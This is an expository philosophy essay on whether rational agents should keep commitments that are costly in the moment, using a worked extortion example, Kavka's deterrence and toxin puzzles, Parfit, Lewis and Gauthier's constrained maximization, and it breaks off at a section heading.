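# The rationality of keeping commitments that are costly in the moment

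## Why a commitment can pay to make and cost to keep

A commitment is an intention, plan or policy that an agent adopts in advance to settle what it will do later. For example, a borrower commits to repaying a loan, or a government commits to giving hostage-takers nothing. Such commitments are awkward for a theory of rational choice because the benefit tends to come before the burden. The benefit comes from how other people act when they expect the agent to follow through. The bank lends the money, and would-be kidnappers choose other targets. The burden comes later, when the borrower already has the money and repaying it can no longer help to secure the loan.

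Economists, game theorists and philosophers have all studied whether a rational agent should keep a commitment when breaking it would be better in the moment. Philosophers usually treat this as a question about dynamic choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as one where a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to serving them. Extortion is a convenient test case because it needs only two parties and one decision from each. Here it means a demand backed by a threat of harm that the extorter would have no reason to prepare if the victim were sure to refuse.

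### A worked case

Suppose an extorter can set up a program that will publish a victim's private files at midnight unless the victim pays. Once the program is running, the extorter has nothing left to decide. The figures here are invented and measure utility, a number for how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. The extorter loses 3 by setting up the program. If the victim pays, the victim loses 10 and the extorter gains 10. If the victim refuses, the victim loses 50.

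| What happens | Victim | Extorter |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, victim pays | −10 | +7 |
| Threat, victim refuses | −50 | −3 |

Because the program in the case above is automatic, only the victim's choice is in doubt. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959, Daniel Ellsberg let the victim resist or comply and the threatener accept or punish. He pointed out that threats are inherently implausible, because punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off. An extorter who still has to decide whether to punish therefore has trouble making the threat credible.

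The standard way to solve a sequence like this is backward induction, which means settling the last choice first and reasoning back to the start. The victim chooses last. Once the threat is under way, the victim gets −10 by paying and −50 by refusing, and so pays. The extorter can work this out beforehand, so it compares +7 from threatening with 0 from doing nothing, and threatens. Neither has made a mistake, yet the victim ends up 10 worse off than if the extorter had done nothing.

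If the extorter instead knows, before spending anything, that this victim will refuse, then threatening would bring it −3 and doing nothing would bring it 0. So it does nothing, and both end at 0. The victim has saved 10 without having to refuse anyone. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the same effect in *The Strategy of Conflict*: a person who appears too obstinate to heed a threat may deter the other side from making it. He added that the person must show this obstinacy before the threatener has committed itself. In this example, it would be too late to deter the extorter once it had spent the 3 and the program was running.

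Oddly, a victim can gain from being unable or unwilling to take its best option, because the option to pay is what makes it worth threatening. When no one else is reacting to a person's choices, an extra option never hurts, because the person can ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that this stops being true once another party is watching and adjusting.

### When the extorter can be wrong

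Real extorters do not know for certain who will pay, so analyzing the case requires expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act leads to it. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), where A is the act, P_A(o) is the probability that A leads to outcome o, U(o) is the utility of o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Under the theory, the rational choice is the act with the highest expected utility.

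If the extorter assigns probability r to the victim paying, threatening has an expected utility of 7r − 3(1 − r) = 10r − 3, while doing nothing has an expected utility of 0. The extorter therefore threatens only if r is above 0.3, so it may threaten even when it thinks the victim will probably refuse.

Let p be the probability that someone with a policy of paying receives a threat, and q the probability that someone with a policy of refusing does. Paying has an expected utility of −10p and refusing has −50q, so refusing is better only when q is less than a fifth of p. If extorters threaten every payer, p = 1 and the two policies break even at q = 0.2. At q = 0.1, refusers lose 5 on average and payers lose 10, so refusing is better. At q = 0.3, refusers lose 15 on average, so paying is better.

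Refusers therefore do better than payers only if they attract less than a fifth as many threats, because here the harm is five times the payment. How hard that is depends on how well extorters can tell the two kinds of victim apart. Suppose half of all victims are payers and the extorter identifies any given victim correctly 90 percent of the time. It will threaten those it identifies as payers, who pay with probability 0.9, and leave alone those it identifies as refusers, who pay with probability 0.1. Payers are then threatened with probability p = 0.9 and lose 9 on average, while refusers are threatened with probability q = 0.1 and lose 5. At 80 percent accuracy, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, so payers lose 8 and refusers lose 10. With these numbers, refusing is the better policy only if the extorter is right more than five times in six. If the extorter cannot tell victims apart at all, it threatens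 everyone or no one, and refusing gains nothing.

### Credibility

Victims could announce in advance that they will never pay, but those who would pay also want extorters to believe this and can say it just as easily. A statement about one's future conduct is credible when the listener has good reason to expect the speaker to act on it when the time comes. In the simplest models, that reason must lie in the speaker's incentives at that time. A victim's announcement is not credible by that standard, because backward induction has already shown that the victim will prefer to pay.

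The usual remedy is external binding, in which the agent removes or penalizes one of its own later options so that keeping the commitment becomes the best or only act. In the worked case, the victim could post a bond of 41 that it forfeits if it pays. Paying would then cost 51 and refusing 50, so refusing would be best even with the threat in place. An extorter who knew about the bond would keep its 3. Schelling collected everyday devices that work this way, including time locks on bank vaults and trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system. He also suggested a law, which he conceded was perhaps impractical, to confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives at once so that the kidnapper would have nobody to negotiate with.

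Promises need the same support. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which benefits the company because nobody would lend to it otherwise. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both would gain if the prisoner could make that promise binding, but they may find no way to do it.

When a bond or a lock is in place, keeping the commitment is the best thing to do, so philosophers have little to argue about. The hard question is whether it is rational for agents without a bond or lock to keep their commitments.

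### A plan that stops being the best plan

Economists call the victim's predicament dynamic inconsistency (or time inconsistency). A plan is dynamically inconsistent when it is best at the outset but the same agent would do better at some later stage by departing from it. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that government policy is prone to this problem, and one of its examples is nearly the same as the extortion case, except that there is no extortionist. Suppose it is best for society that nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain, but that once houses stand there it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People would not move in if they knew the government would never build the levees. Because they know it will build them once the houses are there, they move in, and the army engineers then build the dams and levees.

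Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the choice in each period is the best one then available, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later choices will be made the same way. They proved for a two-period model that such a policy is in general "consistent but suboptimal". People anticipate the second-period policy, so it affects what they do in the first period, and the optimal plan takes account of this effect. The consistent policymaker ignores it, which is right in one sense, because by the second period those people have already acted. An extortion victim who decides in this way ignores how expecting a refusal would affect the extorter's decision to spend the 3.

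Shortsightedness does not explain this conflict, because Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs the entire future. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper for their Nobel prize, also rules out unforeseen shocks and a government that wants something different from its citizens. Weak will does not explain it either. A person who plans to save for retirement but spends the money on a treat has usually come to prefer the treat once it was within reach, whereas the extortion victim prefers losing 10 to losing 50 throughout.

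Governments face the same difficulty with hostages. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) used a simple game to ask when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. Sandler and Arce (2003) summarize the result in *Terrorism & game theory*: the pledge is time inconsistent if the terrorists capture someone valuable enough, because giving in may then harm the government less than holding out. They cite the Reagan administration, which traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986 despite its stated policy.

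The pledge, like the extortion case, also depends on the assumption that the party making the threat gains only from concessions. If a refused threat brought the extorter publicity worth 4 units, the extorter would come out 1 unit ahead even against someone certain to refuse, who would then lose 50.

### One demand or many

A common reason for refusing extortion is that paying invites more of it. This is often a good reason, but it doesn't depend on having made a commitment. Suppose that paying today marks the victim as someone who will face, and meet, further demands of 10 each, while refusing today ends the matter. Refusing costs 40 more than paying now but saves 10 for every later demand it prevents. If it prevents more than four, refusing is the better choice, even when the threat has already been made and the victim has posted no bond. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten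 to sue more effectively than a private motorist for a similar reason, because the company has to consider its reputation in the next accident.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory, reputation works only if the game repeats and the reputation is worth more to its owner than what the owner could gain by sacrificing it in any single round. It has no strategic value in a one-shot game. A victim may enter such a game with a long record of stubbornness, and the extorter may consult that record before deciding, but the victim gains no future benefit from adding to it. If refusing makes sense in that setting, the reason must be something other than deterring future extorters.

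### After the threat has arrived

Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, an essay on the decision theories that developed around the online forum LessWrong, describes a blackmailer who loses a little by making a threat and makes one only after predicting that the victim will pay. Schmied writes that everyone agrees a victim who can commit in advance not to pay should do so. People disagree about what a victim who can't commit in advance should do once threatened.

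The disagreement matters mainly when extorters make mistakes, because a perfectly informed extorter would never threaten a refuser. Suppose there are a thousand payers, who are always threatened (p = 1), and a thousand refusers, who are threatened a tenth of the time (q = 0.1). The payers lose 10 each, or 10,000 in total. About a hundred refusers are threatened and lose 50 each, so refusers as a group lose about 5,000, half as much as the payers. But each refuser who has been threatened must now choose between losing 10 by paying and losing 50 by refusing, and neither choice can undo the threat.

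In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who demands one dollar to keep a secret that would ruin the victim. The victim is certain never to face such a situation again, and refusing would send no signal to anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. Refusers are seldom blackmailed, but he considers this irrelevant because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." This is the act-by-act view, on which an act is rational only if it is the best one available at the time of acting, whatever the agent resolved earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose theory Schwarz is criticizing, hold that the victim should refuse, since agents who reason that way fare better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success, because refusers fare better only if the count includes the threats they never received. Among people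 who face the threat, payers fare better. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz would instead get the benefits of refusal by giving the agent different desires. Expected utility theory doesn't require selfish preferences, and a victim whose pride makes paying feel more than 40 units worse will refuse because it most wants to refuse. That works, but it changes the example and leaves open what to say about a victim who cares only about the 10 and the 50.

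The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen would judge that victim's rationality by how it deliberates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, they hold that a rational agent follows the deliberative procedure that best serves its concerns, even when that procedure calls for an act that does not. A defender of the act-by-act view can grant that the procedure was worth having and still ask why that is a reason to lose another 40 today. The answer also matters before any threat arrives. If there is no reason to refuse once a threat arrives, a rational victim without a bond or a lock can foresee that it will pay. An extorter who knows the victim is rational can foresee this too, and the victim is back at −10.

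## Kavka's puzzles and the view that each act must pay when it is done

The extortion victim's problem also arises in nuclear deterrence. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a nation, N, that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. N has to mean the threat because it fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff, and it is confident that a sincere threat would work. But N knows that if its rival attacked anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might release enough fallout to destroy the human race. N would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

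Kavka called this a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one when it reasonably and correctly believes that four conditions hold:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense, the agent probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offense occurs.
2. Having that intention would very likely deter the offense.
3. The offense and the threatened sanction would both do very great harm, and the sanction would do roughly as much as the offense, or less.
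4. If the offense occurred anyway, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to apply the sanction.

The first condition excludes most real cases, because bluffing is generally a promising alternative. Kavka expected few actual examples, though he noted that nuclear strategists often insisted on a real intention to retaliate. He later rewrote the third condition in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) to account for probabilities as well as the size of the harms. The new version requires that a utilitarian calculation substantially favor having the intention.

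In an invented example, an attack would do 100 units of harm, and retaliation would do another 100. Without a sincere threat, the chance of an attack is 20 percent, so the expected harm is 20. A sincere threat lowers the chance to 1 percent, but an attack would then bring retaliation as well, so the expected harm is 1 percent of 200, or 2. Forming the intention to retaliate therefore reduces the expected harm by 90 percent. Once an attack has happened, though, retaliating adds 100 units of harm and prevents none.

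### The three paradoxes

Most people would accept what Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle: "To intend to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong." A would-be murderer whose victim first dies of a heart attack seems just as bad as one who succeeds. The principle seems to cover conditional intentions too. Someone who resolves to kill a neighbor if the neighbor insults them again is hardly any better if no insult comes.

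Kavka also assumed that when one act has enormously higher expected utility than the alternatives, one should do it. He restricted this assumption to cases where the agent is trying to avert a disaster and where people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent fails to act. He also required that the act carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent, so that people who think such killing is always wrong could still accept the assumption. In a special deterrent situation, the assumption makes it right to form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. Kavka's first paradox is therefore that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do, which contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

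Kavka thinks the principle fails here because it judges an intention only by the intended act. This usually does no harm, since most intentions affect the world only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also has what he calls autonomous effects, which don't depend on the agent carrying it out. If it works, it prevents the circumstances in which the agent would have to act on it. N can therefore strongly want to have the intention while having no desire to retaliate.

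This exception doesn't excuse ordinary extortion. James Sterba defended the traditional principle with the example of a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot someone unless they hand over their money. The gunman also hopes never to carry out the threat, and probably won't have to, yet he is clearly wrong to form the intention. Kavka replied that the gunman is not preventing a serious injustice and that his threat has no utilitarian justification. He then changed the story so that the victim had stolen the money from the gunman, who needs it back to pay for an emergency operation on his child. In that version, Kavka no longer found it clear that the intention was wrong.

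The second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention that it would be right to form. Suppose N's leader recognizes that there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If he doesn't treat them as conclusive reasons for him, he isn't morally good. If he does, but is disposed to retaliate anyway because some other motive is stronger, he isn't rational. He could vow to retaliate, but Kavka counts this as merely trying to form the intention. To intend an act rationally, an agent must base the intention on the reasons he sees for and against the act itself, and the leader knows that these count against retaliating. Kavka calls the good leader "a captive in the prison of his own virtue," because a vengeful leader who would punish an attack at any cost to others would have no such difficulty.

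Kroon (1996) disagrees. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, he argues that fully rational agents can form and keep deterrent intentions, even while knowing that the intended act would be irrational. If he is right, N's leader could deter an attack without having a flawed character, but would still have no good reason to fire once deterrence had failed.

Kavka's third paradox is that it can be morally right for a rational and good agent to corrupt itself deliberately, because that may be the only way to form an intention it ought to have. A vow would not be enough, so the agent would need something like a reeducation program that it expects to change its values. Kavka compares this to a lazy but ambitious student who enrolls at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. He considers the objection that bluffing would be more likely to work, and answers that the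 agent can bluff and try to change at the same time. Thomas Nagel had argued that a justified sacrifice of moral integrity is incoherent, because a person whose act is justified keeps their integrity. Kavka replies that a person can also lose virtue by starting, for good reasons, a process that later makes them worse.

Kavka thought the first paradox gave good reason to limit the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He found the other two much harder to accept but saw no entirely satisfactory way to avoid them.

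All three puzzles have counterparts in which "irrational" replaces "wrong". The moral version can apply without the rational one, as Kavka pointed out in 1987. A defender who wants revenge and cares nothing for foreign civilians may serve his own ends by retaliating, so his retaliation would be immoral without being irrational. Both versions apply if the defender has no interest in revenge and knows that retaliating would do him more harm than good. It is then rational for him to intend to act irrationally, but he can't form that intention while fully rational, and he may have reason to make himself less rational. An extortion victim with only its own money and files at stake faces only the rational version, because refusing wrongs nobody but costs the victim 50 instead of 10.

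### The toxin puzzle

Deterrence involves enemies, risk and mass killing, any of which might distort people's judgment of the case. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives an example without them. An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. He will pay them a million dollars by 10 a.m. tomorrow if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether they have this intention. They don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and they are free to change their mind once it is in the bank.

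Almost anyone would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but by the afternoon drinking the toxin can't gain them anything. A person who realizes this before midnight expects not to drink it, and so doesn't intend to. Planning to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow doesn't work either, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink.

In Kavka's story, the person's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests ways for the person to bind themselves to drinking the toxin. They could promise somebody who would never release them from the promise that they will drink it. They could also sign an agreement to give everything they own to their least favorite political party, or hire a hitman to kill them, if they don't drink it. Any of these would give them a reason to drink it, and so let them intend to. But the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis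 and deliberate forgetting.

Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, rather than a command that a person could simply give themselves at midnight. The million dollars is an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but it is no reason to drink it. Belief is similar, in that people's evidence limits what they can believe.

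In one respect the toxin is a harder test than deterrence, because the person who wins the million must still decide that afternoon whether to drink, whereas N never has to carry out a deterrent intention that works. Kavka used the example to attack the principle that it is rational to carry out any intention that it was rational to form. He thought that even if someone did manage to intend to drink, it would surely be irrational to drink once the money was in the bank. Gauthier came to hold that a rational agent can form the intention and then drink, while Michael Bratman, a philosopher who works on planning, agrees with Kavka that a rational agent can't.

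### Two acts, two verdicts

A defender of the act-by-act view can agree that adopting a commitment is sometimes beneficial even when keeping it is not. David Lewis (1984) argued this in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, against Gauthier's claim that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis accepted the policy but rejected the actions, and saw no contradiction because forming an intention and acting on it are separate acts at separate times, so one can be right and the other wrong. Forming the intention to retaliate helps prevent an attack, but retaliation begins only after prevention has failed. Lewis acknowledged that doing the right thing today might cause someone to do the wrong thing tomorrow, which he found sad but not inconsistent.

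The act-by-act view is at its most persuasive here. What the extortion victim resolved last week doesn't change what it now stands to lose, so anyone who thinks it should refuse needs to explain why. Nor would paying show that the victim takes its plans lightly. People ordinarily revise a plan when a lot is at stake and they learn something important, and the victim has just learned that its attempt at deterrence failed. Kavka makes the same point about N.

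Lewis also considers how to judge the person who performs both acts. He imagines missile crews who form the intention to retaliate because it is the best way to protect their country, and who are then ready to commit massacres that would achieve nothing except vengeance. He calls such a person a strange mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for an overall verdict unless there is a God who has to send the whole person to Heaven or to Hell.

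In a footnote, Lewis raises an objection on Gauthier's behalf. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so a person who implants an intention in himself must also implant a desire to act on it. Acting on it would then satisfy one of his desires and so be rational after all. Lewis answers that the act is rational only in a minimal sense if the new desire doesn't fit with the rest of what the person wants. This bears on Schwarz's proposal to give the extortion victim enough pride to refuse. Refusing serves what the victim cares about overall if the pride is a settled part of its outlook, but by Lewis's standard refusing is still a mistake if a hypnotist installed the pride last week and it clashes with everything else the victim wants.

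Lewis also doubted that nuclear deterrence was ever paradoxical in practice. A commander whose country had just suffered a nuclear attack would know little about what remained of either side, so he couldn't be sure that retaliation would be useless. It might destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired. Lewis thought that an intention to retaliate only when it was right was frightening enough to deter anyone. Kavka was less confident, because deterrence must also work against future leaders who are more willing to take risks.

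Extortion victims also tend to be uncertain. They may not know whether the extorter will keep its word after they pay or come back for more. A victim with these doubts might refuse because refusing seems better at the time. The act-by-act view recommends paying only when paying has the higher expected utility once these doubts are taken into account.

### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) supported separating the two verdicts with an example he called Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who can't arrive for at least fifteen minutes. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children, one by one, unless the man hands over the gold in the safe within five minutes. Handing it over is dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car. But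 if the man ignores the threat, the robber may kill a child to show that he means it.

The man has read *The Strategy of Conflict*, and he has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He drinks it and soon asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats can no longer get him to open the safe, so the robber's best course is to flee. The robber also has less reason to kill the man, who is in no condition to remember the robber's car.

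Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory of rationality, but that what the man does under its influence is irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality". Gauthier objected that the crazy behavior is useful because it convinces the robber that threats won't work. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit therefore changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man no longer has to do anything crazy to convince him, but he still beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do only harm, although the man was right to put himself in the state that causes them and would be wrong to leave it while the robber is in the house.

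The 1984 book also describes two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He makes the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave escapes by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. This visibly makes him someone who always ignores them, so there is no point in threatening him. But one day the bomber forgets, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the belief but irrational to act on it. In his later essay he adds that a rescue party had just landed on the beach, so the man would soon have been free if he had given up the coconut.

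The verdict is easy to accept because the coconut is worth so little. Many readers would probably be less sure about a victim who would lose 40 by paying and 50 by refusing. Still, Parfit needs only one clear example of an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having, and it is hard to deny that this is one. A philosopher who thinks refusers act rationally must explain how the coconut case differs, or say it was rational to die for the coconut, as Gauthier once did.

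### Planning around one's own later choices

People who decide act by act can still plan ahead by predicting their own later choices and adopting only plans that they will then prefer to carry out. This is called sophisticated choice. The economist Robert Strotz described it in the 1950s, in a study of people whose preferences change with time. In the 1970s another economist, Peter Hammond, illustrated it with a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop. His second choice is never to try it, and his last is to become addicted. But once he has tried it, he will prefer to continue. If he is naive, he tries the drug intending to stop and becomes addicted, whereas a sophisticated chooser realizes that he wouldn't stop and so never tries it.

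Schelling was interested in the same kind of conflict, and in *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command* he listed many acts, including smoking, gambling, procrastinating and panicking, about which people's preferences can change by the time they act. The extortion victim's preferences don't change, but it can still reason as a sophisticated chooser does, by working out what it would do if threatened and planning accordingly. Kydland and Prescott's consistent policymaker, who assumes that later policymakers will also do what is best at the time, is in much the same position.

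Sophisticated choosers don't make plans they will abandon, but this alone doesn't get them the benefits of commitment. They miss out on the billionaire's million because they know they wouldn't drink the toxin. An extorter who understands how they think will threaten them, and they will pay.

External binding can help because it changes the later choice in advance. The bonds and time locks in Schelling's work do this, and so do the hitman and the forfeited assets in the toxin story. Kavka notes that a defender can make a threat credible by handing control of retaliation to people known to be eager to punish the offense, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. For economic policy, Kydland and Prescott wanted institutions that would make the rules slow and difficult to change. They suggested that Congress could pass rules that took effect only after two years, which would leave officials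 little room to react to momentary temptations.

Binding oneself is also an act, so someone who holds the act-by-act view can use it to decide how much to spend on a bond. In the earlier extortion case, suppose arranging the bond costs the victim c. Without it, the victim loses 10p on average, where p is the probability of receiving a threat. With it, the victim loses c + 50q on average, where q is the probability that an extorter makes a threat anyway, perhaps because it hasn't noticed the bond. The bond is worth buying if c is less than 10p − 50q. If extorters always threaten unbound victims and never threaten bound ones, the victim should be willing to pay up to 10. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the most it should pay is 4. If p = 1 and q = 0.2, the bond is worth nothing.

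A bond also removes the disagreement between the two verdicts. If a threat arrives by mistake, a rational victim with a large enough bond will refuse, because refusing is its best option. It may regret its bad luck, but it has not chosen the worse option at any stage. Parfit's drug, by contrast, leaves the man's options unchanged but takes away his ability to choose sensibly among them.

### Does the view defeat itself?

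External binding isn't always available. In another of Parfit's examples, a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers a large reward for a ride home, but he has no money with him and would have to pay on arrival. The man can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he was home would be worse for him, so he knows that he wouldn't do it. The stranger can see this and drives away, though he would have taken a trustworthy person home. The man can't solve the problem by simply deciding to pay, because he can't decide to do something that he knows he won't do.

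Critics of the act-by-act view think this makes the view self-defeating. The man spends the night in the desert because he never acts against his own interests, which seems a strange result for a theory that tells people how to serve their interests.

Parfit answers that under what he calls the Self-interest Theory, each person's ultimate aim is that their life go as well as possible. Being someone who never acts against their own interests is not part of that aim, so if this trait makes a person's life worse, the theory implies that they should get rid of it if they can. A person who could change but doesn't, and who suffers as a result, has not followed the theory. Parfit compares this person to a patient who dies after refusing a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, and whose death is therefore no criticism of the doctor.

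Some people might be able to change only by ceasing to believe the Self-interest Theory. The man in the desert might need to become convinced that it is rational to keep promises even when it is worse for him. The Self-interest Theory would then imply that he should try to believe a different theory. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing and argues that it could still be true. False beliefs can be useful, so the usefulness of a belief about rationality is not evidence that the belief is true.

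Kavka has a related reply to the claim that successful agents must be the rational ones. People would have good reason to acquire any trait that everyone agrees is irrational but not ruinous if an eccentric billionaire gave a fortune to everyone who had it and to nobody else. The trait and the acts it produced would still be irrational.

Lewis gave a similar answer in the debate over Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either an opaque box alone or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A highly reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. One-boxers, who take only the opaque box, usually get $1 million, while two-boxers, who take both, usually get $1,000. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis favored taking both because the choice can't affect what is already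 in the boxes. He said that two-boxers like him did not get rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", but he conceded that a one-boxer could consistently reject this explanation, and called the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the same argument, also concludes that the one-boxers' greater wealth doesn't settle the matter. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops a theory for two-boxers on which the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they end up with.

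The act-by-act view is easier to defend in cases of extortion than in Newcomb's problem. A person who takes one box doesn't know what is in it, and can regard the choice as strong evidence that the million is there. An extortion victim already knows it has been threatened, so refusing can't be evidence that it hasn't. Even a victim that considers what its acts indicate as well as what they cause would therefore pay. An argument for refusing has to give weight to what would have happened in situations the victim knows it is not in.

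I think Parfit and Lewis show that the act-by-act view is not contradictory, but people who follow it can still lose out in practice. The man in the desert has no hypnotist with him, and an extortion victim who can neither post a bond nor change character will pay whenever extorters see what that character is. Defenders of the view accept these losses and attribute them to situations that reward irrationality.

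### When giving in is the wrongful act

Moral prohibitions affect Kavka's nation and an extortion victim differently. N can keep its commitment only by killing innocent people. The prohibition on such killing gives N a reason to break the commitment, and the more reliably N obeys it, the less anyone will believe N's threat. An extortion victim keeps its commitment by refusing to do something. Suppose a gang tells a judge to convict an innocent person or see her house burn down. Giving in would be wrong, so she has a moral reason to keep her commitment to refuse. If the gang knows that she would never convict an innocent person, it has no reason to threaten her, even though she has posted no bond.

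Kavka's second paradox doesn't arise for this judge. A rational and good person can intend to refuse, because she has good reasons for the refusal itself. The Wrongful Intentions Principle also supports her commitment. If she planned to give in to any serious threat, she would be intending to do something wrong, even if no threat ever came.

The question is harder when the harm would fall on other people. In a footnote, Kavka describes a villain who credibly threatens to kill a great many hostages unless a certain good man corrupts himself. Kavka's assumption about high stakes implies that the man should do it. Someone who regards self-corruption as absolutely forbidden would refuse, and the villain would kill the hostages. Lewis held that consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, is wrong as everyday ethics but right as a limiting case. Someone who agreed would refuse many wrongful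 demands but would still give in to a terrible enough threat.

A prohibition on wrongful acts also does not protect a victim against demands for something it is free to hand over. If the extorter wants only money, and paying would wrong nobody, the prohibition does not rule out paying, and the victim must still choose between losing 10 and losing 50.

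## Gauthier's case for constrained maximization

Parfit thought that his stranded driver had reason to become someone who would pay for the ride home, but that paying would still be irrational. David Gauthier disagreed. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that a rational person would choose to be disposed to keep fair agreements, and that acting on this disposition is therefore rational too, even when breaking the agreement would benefit the person more.

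Gauthier was answering the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who thinks people should keep their agreements only when it benefits them. Uzan-Milofsky (2006) explains in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* that Hobbes's own answer was political and relied on a sovereign powerful enough to make people comply. Such a sovereign is a form of external binding. Gauthier wanted an answer that would work even if nobody enforced the agreement.

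Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, had already traced the problem to how people choose rather than what they want. His egoist may value almost anything, including some kinds of good for other people, and tries to get as much of it as possible. Gauthier accepted this as rational in parametric choice, where the chooser's surroundings don't respond to the choice. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian won't be there, and Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza. Jane has to estimate only how likely the pizza delivery is. But if Brian wants to go only when Jane does, each must choose in light of what the other expects. Gauthier called this strategic choice and argued that egoists who face it can end up further from their goals than some people who aren't egoists.

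### The two dispositions

Gauthier's main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people decides whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can influence the other's decision. He scaled the payoffs so that defecting against a cooperator is worth 1 and cooperating with a defector is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u'' to each person, and mutual defection is worth a smaller amount, u'. Here u'' is 2/3 and u' is 1/3.

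| Your payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2/3 | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | 1/3 |

Defecting gets you 1/3 more than cooperating, whatever your partner does. But if you both reason this way, you each get 1/3 instead of the 2/3 you would each get by cooperating.

A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the highest expected utility, given what it expects others to do, so it defects. A constrained maximizer is willing to act on what Gauthier called a joint strategy, which Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, defines as a combination of strategies, one for each person. The constrained maximizer does its part if the outcome would be nearly fair and optimal were everyone to do theirs, and if it expects to do better by cooperating, given how it thinks the others will behave, than it would if everyone acted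 individually. ("Optimal" means nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.) Otherwise it behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

Suppose a constrained maximizer thinks its partner will cooperate with probability s. Cooperating then has an expected utility of 2s/3. The constrained maximizer cooperates if this is more than the 1/3 that each would get if both acted individually, which is the case when s is above 1/2. At s = 0.8, it cooperates and expects 0.53, although it could expect 0.87 by defecting. At s = 0.4, it defects to avoid being exploited.

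Constrained maximization is more than far-sighted maximizing. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a far-sighted maximizer and a constrained maximizer may both start by cooperating and then copy their partner's previous move. But McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that if the number of rounds is fixed, only a constrained maximizer will cooperate in the last one, provided it expects its partner to be a constrained maximizer too. The partner has no later round in which to reward it.

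The fairness requirement also protects constrained maximizers from bad bargains. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, describes Gauthier's distinction between narrowly compliant people, who accept only nearly fair and optimal terms, and broadly compliant people, who accept any terms that leave them better off than if nobody cooperated. If others know that you will settle for anything above 1/3, they have no reason to offer you much more. An extortion victim who is known to pay is vulnerable for a similar reason.

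### When everyone can see who will cooperate

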